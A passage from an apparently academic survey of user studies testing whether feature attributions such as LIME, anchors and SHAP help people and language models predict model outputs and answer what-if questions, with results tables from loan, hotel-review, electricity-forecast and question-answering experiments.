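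Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students looked at ten of a model's predictions and then predicted its output on ten new cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. One model predicted income and another predicted whether a released prisoner would be arrested again. Each student saw LIME explanations for one model and anchors for the other. The students then predicted how a system that answers questions about pictures would answer 20 questions about each of two images, before and after seeing an explanation.

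Unlike Hase and Bansal's participants, the students could say "I don't know" and were told to make a prediction only if they were very confident. Coverage is the percentage of cases in which they made a prediction, and precision is the percentage of those predictions that were correct. Each cell of the table gives precision, then coverage.

| Explanations seen | Income | Re-arrest | First image | Second image |
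|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 / 80 | 83 / 64 | 62 / 40 | 68 / 31 |
| One from LIME | 68 / 89 | 98 / 55 | 58 / 72 | 76 / 54 |
| One anchor | 100 / 43 | 98 / 25 | 93 / 32 | 99 / 27 |
| Two from LIME | 90 / 79 | 73 / 63 | | |
| Two anchors | 87 / 62 | 96 / 45 | | |

With anchors, the students answered less often, but at least 87% of their answers were correct. With LIME, that share varied from 58% to 98%. After one explanation, the students took between a third and two thirds as long per prediction with anchors as with LIME. On the first image, one LIME explanation made the students more confident but no more accurate. They answered almost twice as many questions as before, and a slightly smaller share of their answers was correct.

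LIME did better than anchors in all six comparisons on the share of all cases that students predicted correctly, estimated roughly by multiplying precision by coverage. For the first image, students answered about 41% of questions correctly with LIME, against 30% with the anchor. But they also answered about 30% wrongly with LIME, against 2% with the anchor. Which explanation is better therefore depends on how much harm a confident mistake does. The drop in LIME's precision on re-arrest from 98% to 73% after a second explanation also suggests that the samples are small.

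Participants could decline to answer, which may be why anchors did so well in this study but showed no clear benefit in Hase and Bansal's tests. A rule that covers a quarter of cases is much more useful to people who can skip the rest than to people who must answer every question.

Anchors are also of limited use for what-if questions, because they describe what is sufficient for a prediction, not what is necessary. The prediction will probably stay the same if the changed input still satisfies the rule, but otherwise the anchor can't be used to predict the output. The anchor for the "bittersweet" review was the word "bittersweet" alone, so it didn't help participants predict the output for the version that said "teary". For cases near the decision threshold, anchors can become so specific that almost any change breaks them. Ribeiro and colleagues show one with nine conditions, for a man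 whom the model gave a 57% chance of a high income. They suggest that LIME may be more informative in such cases, though people may still apply its weights too widely.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found further evidence that people read too much into importance scores. They asked 200 people to judge statements about four kinds of explanation, including some statements that the explanation neither supported nor ruled out. Feature importance was one of the two kinds people understood best and one of the two they most often over-interpreted. People who made this mistake were more confident than those who recognized that the explanation didn't contain the information.

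### Later tests with people

Other studies have found that attributions help people predict a model's output in some tasks but not others. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* reports the largest of these studies, with 1,150 participants recruited online. The study assigned each person to a single condition, with or without explanations, to avoid practice effects. Participants studied images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new images shown without explanations.

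Heatmaps helped most with a model that used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. By the last session, participants who had learned with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, an attribution method for image models, correctly predicted the model's output 84% of the time, compared with 63% for participants who had seen no heatmaps. Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave smaller but significant gains with a model that identified leaves. None of the six methods helped with a model that confused two species of fox.

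The researchers' explanation is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a model uses, but not which features of those parts affect its output. When the background determines the output, knowing the location is enough to predict it. But someone who learns that a model uses a fox's ears to identify its species still doesn't know which ear shape indicates which species.

All of those tests used new images. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) instead asked people with experience in machine learning whether blurring part of a picture would change the prediction of a model that detects trains and buses. Participants were right 57% of the time without explanations and 58% to 65% of the time with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, but the study was too small to show whether such gains are real. When the model detected no train or bus in the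 original picture, blurring did not change its prediction. Asked to describe the model, 83% of participants without explanations mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The heatmaps may have distracted participants from a rule they could have learned from the examples alone.

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested SHAP and LIME on tabular data. They asked 46 technically trained people to predict whether a model would put a home in a low, medium or high price class, based on five unnamed features. After seeing three explained examples, the SHAP group got 15 of 44 predictions right and the LIME group 20 of 48. Random guessing would get a third right. The researchers then added explained examples from close to the decision boundary, including counterfactual and misclassified ones.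 The totals rose to 23 of 44 and 31 of 48, although participants were answering the same questions a second time. LIME labels each weight with a range of feature values, such as "0.26 to 0.36", which seems to have helped with questions about a single feature. People using SHAP struggled to find the value at which a feature's effect would change direction.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) comes closest to the rejected loan applicant's situation. John-Mathews asked 400 adults in France to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros over 26 months. A quarter got no explanation, a quarter got Shapley scores, a quarter got counterfactuals giving the loan amount and the duration at which the decision would change, and a quarter got a points system from a simpler model that made the same decision. Each test had two questions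 and a maximum score of 2.

| | None | Shapley scores | Counterfactuals | Points system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this feature count for or against you? | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| How should you change the amount and duration? | 0.49 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| What would happen if other features were different? | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.22 |

The people shown Shapley scores did best on the question they could answer from the scores, so they had evidently read them correctly. On both kinds of what-if question they did no better than people given no explanation. Yet they agreed more strongly that they could change their application to get the loan (4.46 out of 7, compared with 3.97).

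One surprising correct answer was that asking for 3,500 euros would have improved their chances but asking for 1,000 would not. Most people would presumably guess the opposite, and a score showing that the loan amount mattered gives them no reason to change their minds. The counterfactuals roughly doubled the number of correct answers about the amount and duration, but people who saw them did worse on questions about the other features than the group with no explanation. These are preliminary results from a short paper about one loan application.

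## Whether attributions help people edit a text to change the model's output

In most of the studies so far, people predicted a model's output for inputs someone else had chosen. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2022), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, also had people change the input themselves. Participants studied a model that classifies hotel reviews as genuine or fake, then edited reviews to make the model less confident in its original answer. Seeing highlights from popular attribution methods didn't make people better at this once the highlights were removed, but seeing a list of words that mattered across all reviews did.

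### Seven groups and two models

The models learned from a public dataset of 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half are genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers wrote the other half, according to *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), which used the same data. Arora and colleagues chose the task partly because people can tell the two kinds apart only about 60% of the time, so participants would have few preconceptions about how a model distinguishes them.

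One of the models was a logistic regression on a "bag of words", which ignores word order and gives each word in its vocabulary a fixed weight, or coefficient. The model converts a weighted sum of the words in a review into a probability that the review is fake. It classified 87.8% of reviews correctly. The other model was BERT, a neural network from Google that takes a word's context into account. After further training on the hotel reviews, it classified 89.8% correctly.

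Each model had a control group that saw no explanations. A second group for the linear model saw words highlighted according to the model's coefficients. BERT had four more groups. One saw highlights from LIME, and another saw highlights from Integrated Gradients. For the other two, the researchers trained a linear "student" model to imitate BERT's predictions on about 13,700 more hotel reviews. Both groups saw words highlighted according to the student's coefficients, and one also saw a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each of the two classes.

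The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the additional reviews. This figure is hard to interpret, because those reviews also came from TripAdvisor and BERT may have classified most of them as genuine.

The 173 participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 25 in each group. They received $20 for a 90-minute session, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each prediction they flipped. Each session had 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. Hase and Bansal had put their test at the end, and their participants struggled to remember what they had learned.

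For each review, the participant guessed the model's prediction, saw the answer, and then had up to three minutes to edit the text. In both phases, the prediction and the model's confidence updated after each edit. Highlights appeared only in training, and they also updated after each edit. Edits had to preserve the guest's experience of the hotel, so a participant could change "My husband and I" to "We" but couldn't add that the staff was unfriendly.

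Arora and colleagues measured how often people correctly guessed the model's prediction, how often their edits changed it, and how much the edits lowered the model's confidence in its original class.

### Why editing tests something different

Predicting the linear model's output requires a rough idea of all the important weights in a review, because the class depends on their sum. Suppose the words that point to "fake" add up to 2.1 and the words that point to "genuine" add up to −1.7. The total is 0.4, so the model predicts "fake". Someone who knows only that "family" contributes 0.5 can't work out the prediction, but they know that deleting "family" will make the model less confident that the review is fake. In this case, deleting it lowers the total to −0.1, which flips the prediction to "genuine".

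Arora and colleagues say they added the editing task because people may learn a few of a model's associations without learning how they combine. Editing is also closer to a what-if question, because a person who deliberately edits a text expects the edit to have some effect, and running the model shows whether they were right.

By contrast, people may be able to guess the model's prediction for a new review correctly without knowing anything about the model. Someone who only judges whether each review is fake, and is right 60% of the time, will match BERT's prediction about 58% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated to BERT's. The control group for BERT matched its predictions 57.1% of the time.

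Editing is easier than counterfactual simulation in one respect, because people choose which changes to try. They made 7.5 edits per review on average and needed only one to work. Someone who does well at editing therefore knows some changes that affect the output, but may not be able to predict the effect of a change someone else proposes.

### What helped, and for how long

The table gives the averages for each group. The last two columns are in percentage points.

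| Group | Correct guesses | Flipped in training | Flipped in test | Confidence lowered in training | Confidence lowered in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, no explanation | 54.5% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear model, its coefficients | 53.1% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, no explanation | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
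| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, student's coefficients | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's coefficients and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

The training and test reviews were different, so the useful comparisons are between groups in the same phase.

The linear model's coefficients helped people a lot while they could see them. In the test, without them, the group that had seen the coefficients flipped almost no more predictions than the control group, though it lowered the model's confidence by about 3 points more. Arora and colleagues describe this difference in confidence as significant at the 5% level, but their table of effects marks it as significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 6.0. The evidence that people learned something lasting about the linear model is therefore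 weak.

LIME didn't help people edit texts to change BERT's output, even when its highlights were on the screen. Integrated Gradients did help at that stage, raising the share of flipped predictions by about 9 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared in the test. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out an attribution method helping with a particular model.

During training, the student's coefficients helped more than either method. In the test, people who had seen only the student's highlights flipped about 7 points more predictions than the control group, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The result was clearest for the group that also had the word list, which flipped 31.6% of predictions in the test, about 19 points more than the control group (confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6).

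For BERT, the two editing measures, the average fall in confidence and the share of predictions flipped, provide almost the same information. Dividing the first by the second gives between 70 and 79 points for every group in both phases. This suggests that people's edits usually either flipped BERT's prediction or barely affected it.

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. The group with the word list flipped the most predictions but guessed slightly worse than the control group, which supports the view that the two tasks require different knowledge.

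### Highlights for one review and weights for all of them

These results may suggest that people need a rule that carries over to new inputs. A LIME or Integrated Gradients score describes a word's role in one review, and BERT may treat the same word differently in another. The student model gives each word the same weight in every review, so people can reuse what they learn about it.

The list also included words that weren't in the review, so people could use it to choose words to add as well as words to remove. In the test, 18.2% of people's insertions and 23.7% of their deletions contained words from the list.

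LIME failed even though people paid attention to its highlights. In the LIME group, 67.2% of first substitutions replaced a word from the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review, the highest share for any type of highlight. The share would have been about 20% if people had ignored the highlights. But changing the words that LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than changing those highlighted by Integrated Gradients or the student.

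The results for the linear model fit the carry-over reading less well. Its coefficients are the same for every review and describe the model exactly, whereas the student only approximates BERT. Yet people who had seen the coefficients did little better in the test than the control group. Evidently, weights that apply to every review weren't enough when people saw them only as highlights, one review at a time. The list may have worked because it stated the rule directly, so people didn't have to infer it from 20 reviews.

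The BERT groups that saw highlights but no list provide more limited support for global weights. In the test, the student's group flipped clearly more predictions than the LIME group, but its confidence interval overlaps with that of the Integrated Gradients group. No group saw the list without highlights. There was also no group that saw a list compiled from LIME or Integrated Gradients scores over many reviews, and such a list might have worked as well as the student's.

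### The effect of hiding the explanations

Arora and colleagues hid the highlights during the test to find out what people had learned, so the test also measured memory. For Integrated Gradients, forgetting could account for the whole loss. The results from training are more relevant to someone who can always see the explanation, such as a rejected applicant with a printed list of scores. Those results are more favorable to Integrated Gradients but not to LIME.

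A list of 40 words is also easier to memorize than highlights that change with each review. People working at home could have written the list down, and they had a small financial incentive to do so.

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, tested people with and without explanations in view, using a model that predicts house prices. Each of the 160 participants saw one of four kinds of explanation:

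- a single linear formula for all houses
- separate formulas for typical and unusual houses
- a formula for typical houses, with adjustments for unusual ones
- a new formula for each house.

People who had learned from the single formula did worst. Before seeing the explanation for a new house, they misjudged the model's price by about $270,000 on average, compared with $173,000 for the other groups. The single formula was easy to reuse, but it described the model poorly, with an average error of about $68,000, compared with $32,000 for the formulas fitted to each house.

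The formulas for individual houses helped while people could see them. Without the formulas, people who had learned from them did worse on unusual houses than people who had learned either version of the two-part rule. Bo and colleagues' results therefore support the idea that people need a rule they can carry over to other cases, provided the rule is also accurate. The student model's word weights seem to have met both conditions for BERT.

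The results of Jalali and colleagues suggest that people may also be able to infer a rule from local explanations if they see enough different cases. Arora and colleagues' participants had only 20 training reviews, and many of the words that matter to BERT may have appeared in them once or not at all.

### Whether the result extends to other tasks

Fake hotel reviews are a favorable case for a word list. The bag-of-words model was only 2 points less accurate than BERT, so individual words carry most of the information needed for the task. A list would be less useful for a model that depends on combinations of words, such as "not bad".

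A later study of a similar task also found little benefit from local explanations, though it tested prediction and not editing. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, asked 36 students to predict whether a detector would classify a text as written by a person or by ChatGPT. They chose the texts so that what the students learned from the explained ones might apply to the new ones. Accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4% after the students saw LIME explanations. It rose from 75.5% to 77.8% with SHAP and hardly changed with anchors, and neither change was significant. The students still rated LIME the most useful of the three. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that LIME's explanations may have appealed to them because they were short, with at most ten words, while SHAP scored every word.

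The loan study by John-Mathews is a similar case with tabular data. The points system that helped people most with what-if questions was also a rule that applied to every applicant, since it consisted of the whole-number coefficients of a logistic regression. It described the bank's model exactly, and people could consult it while they answered.

People need less help when they already understand the subject, and most people already know which words sound positive or negative. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 crowd workers replace individual words in film reviews to flip a sentiment model's prediction. With highlights and live feedback, the workers succeeded for 48.8% of the reviews, a higher rate than any group achieved with the hotel reviews. Every participant had access to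 highlights, so the study doesn't show how much they contributed. Many of the successful edits also changed the meaning, as independent raters judged that only 58% of the flipped reviews kept their original sentiment.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether adding global explanations to local ones helps people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the studies showing a benefit involved tasks such as predicting whether someone will reoffend, where people wanted to know how each variable affected the outcome. In the studies that found no benefit, people could check an explanation by reading the text, and the global explanations only added work. Hotel reviews are also text, but reading one doesn't show why a model would classify it as fake, which may be why the word list was worth the extra effort.

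## Whether a program or language model can predict changed outputs from an attribution

When people fail to predict a model's response to a change from its attributions, either the scores lack the necessary information or people don't know how to use it. Training a program on the scores can help show which, because with enough examples it should find most of the useful patterns. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained small neural networks this way and then gave people the same questions.

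Each question asked whether raising one feature would raise a model's output. General knowledge was no help, because Chen and colleagues made up a new model for every question. They started from a function of two features,

$$30 \pm \bigl[(x_1 - c_1)^2 - (x_2 - c_2)^2\bigr],$$

and picked the sign and the turning points $c_1$ and $c_2$ at random. As $x_2$ increases, the output either climbs to a peak at $c_2$ and then falls, or falls to a low point there and then climbs. They trained a tree-based model on 5,000 points from each function and calculated its attributions for one input. The program saw the input, the output and the scores, and had to answer whether the output would rise with $x_2$.

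Chen and colleagues gave some programs LIME scores, some SHAP scores and some no scores. For a fourth group, they replaced the tree-based model with a generalized additive model (GAM), in which each feature's score is the value of its own function.

| Scores shown | Program, 4 training examples | Program, 100 examples | Program, 1,000 examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.9% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
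| SHAP | 56.3% | 57.3% | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| GAM | 56.0% | 57.3% | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| None | 52.1% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |

Four examples were enough for the program to get most answers right with LIME, but even after 1,000 examples with SHAP it was only about 5 points better than a program given no scores. That gap is within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues also used a different type of program, which needed 64 examples to learn to use LIME and never got above 58% with SHAP.

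The formula for SHAP in additive models shows why. The training data for each model lies evenly within 5 units of the turning point, so $(x_2 - c_2)^2$ averages about 8.3. When the function has a peak, the SHAP value of $x_2$ is therefore

$$\phi_2 = 8.3 - (x_2 - c_2)^2,$$

which depends on the distance from the peak but not on the side. For an input of 12, the score is 7.3 if the peak is at 13, where raising the feature raises the output. It is also 7.3 if the peak is at 11, where raising the feature lowers the output. The GAM's scores have the same problem. LIME's scores do distinguish the two cases, because the slope of its fitted line changes sign at the peak. SHAP isn't completely useless here, because the turning point always lies between 10 and 15, which rules out one side for some inputs.

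Chen and colleagues chose these functions because every input lies clearly on one side of the turning point, so every question has a definite answer. The results show that SHAP scores can lack almost all of the information, but not how often this happens with models that banks or hospitals use.

The human participants were 80 online workers, 20 in each group. They saw the features as the height and length of a piece of furniture and the output as its price, and had to predict whether a longer item would cost more. They answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. The LIME group did significantly better than the others, but performance within it varied widely. Chen and colleagues think that many of its members learned to use the scores while others did not, which suggests that people can fail to predict the output even when the scores contain the information they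 need.

In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive score means the measurement contributes to a high price. Many took this to mean that increasing the measurement would increase the price, so the final study used a vaguer definition. With SHAP, the participants' interpretation would be right half the time on average, since the score is the same on both sides of the turning point.

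The same scores were much more useful for other questions. After 1,000 examples, the program could use a person's SHAP scores to predict with 99.3% accuracy whether a model would classify that person's income as high. This is unsurprising, because the scores add up to the output minus a constant. SHAP was also better than LIME for detecting whether someone had filled in missing ages in the training data with the average age. Given scores for 1,000 people, the program detected this error every time with SHAP and 76% of the time with LIME, while humans detected it 67% of the time with SHAP and 48% with LIME.

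### Forecasts of household electricity use

A language model that answers a user's what-if question usually has no training examples for the model it is discussing, though it may know a good deal about the subject. Lukassen and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could use SHAP values to predict changes in a forecast of electricity use.

The forecasts came from XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Lukassen and colleagues trained it on 140 weeks of data from a house near Paris and tested it on the next 60. The model's nine features were the house's consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. Its forecasts were off by an average of about 21 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and the house used about 178 kWh in a typical week.

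For each of the 60 weeks, they changed the three features with the largest SHAP values and ran the forecasting model again. They raised or lowered past consumption by 25%, moved the week of the year by 13 weeks, and added two public holidays. The language model then had to predict whether the new forecast would be higher, lower or similar (a change of less than 5%). It received the original features, the original forecast, the SHAP values, the forecasting model's average errors and the proposed changes.

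In a second condition, the predictor also saw a narrative of up to 200 words about the original forecast. A narrator, a language model that puts another method's explanation into prose, wrote the narrative from the same information. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each acted as both narrator and predictor.

For the week of November 9, 2009, the predictors worked from a forecast of 175.4 kWh and its SHAP values. The three largest were +24.0 for the week of the year, −13.5 for consumption six weeks earlier and −11.8 for consumption in the previous week. The house had used 184.7 kWh in the previous week, slightly more than average, yet this lowered the forecast. If the model were linear, the −11.8 would imply that using more electricity one week lowers the forecast for the next, which is hard to believe. More likely, 184.7 kWh was low for November. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is correct,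 so it doesn't show how a 25% increase would change the forecast.

General knowledge might be more helpful. Moving the week back by 13 would put it in mid-August, when a house near Paris needs no heating, so anyone could guess that the forecast would fall.

| | SHAP values | SHAP values and narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, both predictors | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 46.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% | 61.7% |
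| Correct when the forecast rose | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| Correct when the forecast fell | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| Correct when the forecast stayed similar | 18.8% | 25.0% |

The 4.6-point gain from the narratives was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.79 to 2.37, where 1 means no effect.

Lukassen and colleagues point out that both conditions beat the 33.3% expected from random guessing. But the forecast rose in 28 of the 60 weeks, so always answering "higher" would be right 46.7% of the time. GPT-4o matched that accuracy with SHAP values alone. In that condition, the two predictors together gave 64 correct answers out of 120, only eight more than always answering "higher" would have given.

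Much of the difficulty was in recognizing small changes. When the forecast moved by more than 5% and the predictor named a direction, it was right 68% of the time with SHAP values alone and 72% with both SHAP values and narratives. Three features changed at once, so the results don't show how well the predictors would do if only one feature changed.

The larger problem is that every condition included the SHAP values, so the experiment can't show whether they helped. A predictor given only the features, the forecast and some knowledge of how households use electricity might have done just as well. *Evaluating Explainable AI* included a round without explanations for this reason, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also argues that such a baseline is important for isolating what an explanation adds.

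Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the narratives added little because SHAP values already encode the directional information needed for such predictions. This is doubtful, since SHAP values do not in general contain that information, and the predictors' low accuracy gives little reason to think they did here. A simpler explanation is that the narratives mostly restated the scores and so lacked the same information.

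The predictors were usually confident even when they were wrong. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 for 77% of their wrong answers when given SHAP values alone, and for 71% when given a narrative. The ratings were slightly more informative with a narrative. Answers rated 5 were right 71% of the time and answers rated 3 were right 24% of the time, compared with 56% and 41% without a narrative. This difference was significant in one statistical test but not in a related one.

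### Narratives about the wrong week

Lukassen and colleagues had predictors judge whether a forecast's error was small, medium, large or very large. To test whether the content of the narratives mattered, they gave some predictors a narrative about a different week as a placebo. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, narratives from the same procedure had scored above 4 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility.

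Accuracy was 45.0% without a narrative, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one, and none of these differences was significant. Always answering "medium" would have scored 48.3%. The right narratives raised confidence by a small but significant amount. The wrong ones raised it by nearly as much, but that increase just missed significance. A narrative seems to have made the predictors more confident even when it described another week.

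A longer version of this experiment included a condition without SHAP values. Adding them raised accuracy from 35.8% to 38.3%, which could easily be chance. This is the study's only direct evidence on what SHAP values contribute, and it concerns the size of an error rather than the effect of a change. In another experiment, the predictors studied five earlier weeks before judging a new one, and narratives about those weeks didn't significantly help either.

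In the last experiment, narratives made the predictors worse at recognizing unreliable forecasts. Lukassen and colleagues replaced the consumption figures for previous weeks with implausible ones, such as winter figures at least about 15% below the lowest in the data, and recalculated the forecasts and SHAP values. The narratives described the misleading SHAP values as if nothing were wrong. The predictors, asked whether each forecast was reliable, recognized only 30% of the altered cases as unreliable without a narrative and 15% with one. GPT-4o recognized almost none in either condition, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 55% without a narrative to 29% with one.

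All five experiments used the same house and the same 60 weeks. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025. A newer model might well detect the implausible figures. With more background knowledge of electricity use, it might also answer the what-if questions better, but it couldn't recover information that the SHAP values don't contain.

### Another question about the same passage

Hong and Roth did include a condition without explanations, and found that some attributions considerably improved a language model's predictions. They had three small language models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini saw a question and the small model's answer, then had to predict how the same model would answer another question about the same passage. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the small model was supposed to reply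 "NA" to those.

Hong and Roth computed the attributions with MExGen, a method that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the model's answer, using a version of SHAP. They put the highest-scoring sentence or word into a fixed phrase, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the attribution as fluent prose. For comparison, they collected the small models' own justifications, written after the answer, and their step-by-step reasoning, written before it.

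The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly, in percentage points, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
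| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The test behind the sentence result, which seems favorable to attributions, differs from the what-if questions about loans or electricity. It changes only the question, which has no score, and keeps the passage that the scores describe. Knowing which sentence the model used to answer one question doesn't directly show how it will answer another.

The highlighted sentence may instead have helped by revealing part of the passage, possibly including the answer to the second question. In their general description of the method, Hong and Roth say the predictor sees the passage, but the prompts in their appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and, where there is one, the explanation. If those prompts are complete, GPT-5-mini had to guess how a model would answer from a passage it couldn't read, apart from any sentence quoted in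 the explanation.

Hong and Roth partly tested this by quoting random sentences from the passages instead. For Llama, a random sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked one, so most of the gain depends on which sentence is quoted. They conclude that the attribution carries specific information about the model's behavior. Another possible explanation is that the sentence that answers the first question is also more useful than a random one for the second. The unanswerable questions in this dataset were written to resemble answerable ones, so two questions about a passage can concern the same fact.

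The weak results for rewriting also fit the view that the quoted text itself helped. In one example, the question was who patented an engine. The top sentence mentions the engine that Arthur Woolf patented in 1805 and a method invented in 1804 to reduce heating and cooling in engines. The rewritten version keeps Woolf and the patent but drops the 1804 invention, which another question might have been about. Single words did not help, which also fits this view because they supply almost no text.

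Other results are harder to explain in this way. Adding the top word to the top sentence removes no information, yet for Llama it cut the gain almost in half. When DeepSeek-R1 rather than GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's outputs, the top sentence raised accuracy by only 3.9 points. The benefit of an attribution therefore depended heavily on its wording and on which language model made the predictions.

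Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning still improved DeepSeek-R1's predictions by 17.9 points, but much of the benefit to both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini had little to do with the particular model being predicted. Hong and Roth also had GPT-5-mini predict one small model's answers from another's reasoning. The model's own reasoning helped by only 0.4 to 5 points more. In one case, the reasoning behind the first answer included the fact that the passage doesn't mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The second question was when that office was founded, so GPT-5-mini could infer that the right answer was "NA". This inference relied on information about the passage, and any competent model would probably have given the same answer.

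Hong and Roth also trained a smaller language model to imitate the answers of each of the three. It could read the passages but saw explanations only in training. Adding top-sentence explanations to the training data changed its accuracy on new questions by between −1.0 and 0.2 points, while adding step-by-step reasoning still helped. The top sentences may have helped little because the model already had the whole passage, but learning from explanations in training is also a different task from reading one when answering a question.

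### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

A language model can often predict another model's output by working out the right answer itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this shortcut in tests where language models predict how a text classifier will label new texts. The same shortcut could affect predictions about changed inputs, though these tests did not cover them.

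The study used four language models with between 8 and about 15 billion parameters and six sets of texts, including film reviews and short biographies. Each language model read a description of the task and, in some conditions, 20 example texts, each with the classifier's label and an explanation. It then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifier had mislabeled about half of the texts, so a language model could not score well by giving the correct labels.

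With the film reviews from one source, IMDB, the language models evidently did little more than judge the reviews themselves. Without examples or explanations, all four gave the correct label for more than 90% of the reviews, but in every condition they matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time.

On several other datasets, the language models matched the classifier more than 70% of the time without seeing any of its labels. They must have made at least 40% of the same mistakes. This could happen if some texts, such as a biography of a physician who also performs surgery, are hard for any model to classify.

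The language models' predictions with and without explanations agreed between 77% and 90% of the time on average. LIME scores for the example texts slightly but significantly improved the predictions of only one of the four language models, and made those of another significantly worse. Poché and colleagues also compared ten attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and found no significant differences among them. Either the methods were equally informative or the language model made little use of any of them. Explicitly instructing a language model to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed with that output, generally made the predictions worse.

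Replacing meaningful labels such as "surgeon" with names like "Class_0" can block the shortcut, because the language model then has to learn what the labels mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues found that this creates another shortcut. The best explanation in that test was one they had designed to be worthless. It only linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon" and contained nothing about how the classifier worked, but it let the language model go back to classifying the texts itself. A quoted sentence from a passage may have helped GPT-5-mini in a similar way.

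Poché and colleagues say that their results don't prove that language models ignore explanations. The language models they tested were fairly small and didn't reason before answering. Explanations helped most on texts with closely related emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which were harder for the language models to classify themselves.

The shortcut could account for all of the predictors' success in the electricity test, because that test had no condition without SHAP values. In the passage test, the comparison controls for what GPT-5-mini could work out from the questions alone, but not for what it could work out from text in the explanation. Showing it the full passage in both conditions would help control for that text. Chen and colleagues' test avoids the problem, because its questions about furniture prices have no right answer apart from the made-up model's.

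A language model that relies on general knowledge instead of the attribution can still answer a practical question correctly if the model being explained responds to a change as most people would expect. But people most need an explanation when that model does something unexpected, as in John-Mathews's study, where asking for a larger loan improved the applicant's chances.

Poché and colleagues recommend that such tests include more of the classifier's errors, along with tasks that language models can't easily solve from what they already know. Tests with what-if questions would similarly include changes to which the model responds in a surprising way. Chen and colleagues' made-up models would also work if a language model replaced the trained program and answered with and without the scores. The language model could do well with LIME by following the sign of the score, but the same strategy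 would be right only half the time with SHAP.

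## A language model's what-if answer from SHAP values, examined line by line

Accuracy tests measure how often a language model's what-if answers are wrong, but going through a single answer shows where its content comes from. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) contains a suitable example, a conversation written by GPT-4 between a bank's explanation system and an applicant whose loan the bank's model has denied. The paper uses it to illustrate how language models can help people understand "how adjustments to their input data might change the outcome". The system has the applicant's SHAP values for four features.

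| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 580 | −0.35 |
| Annual income | $28,000 | −0.25 |
| Existing debt | $10,000 | −0.15 |
| Employment length | not stated | +0.10 |

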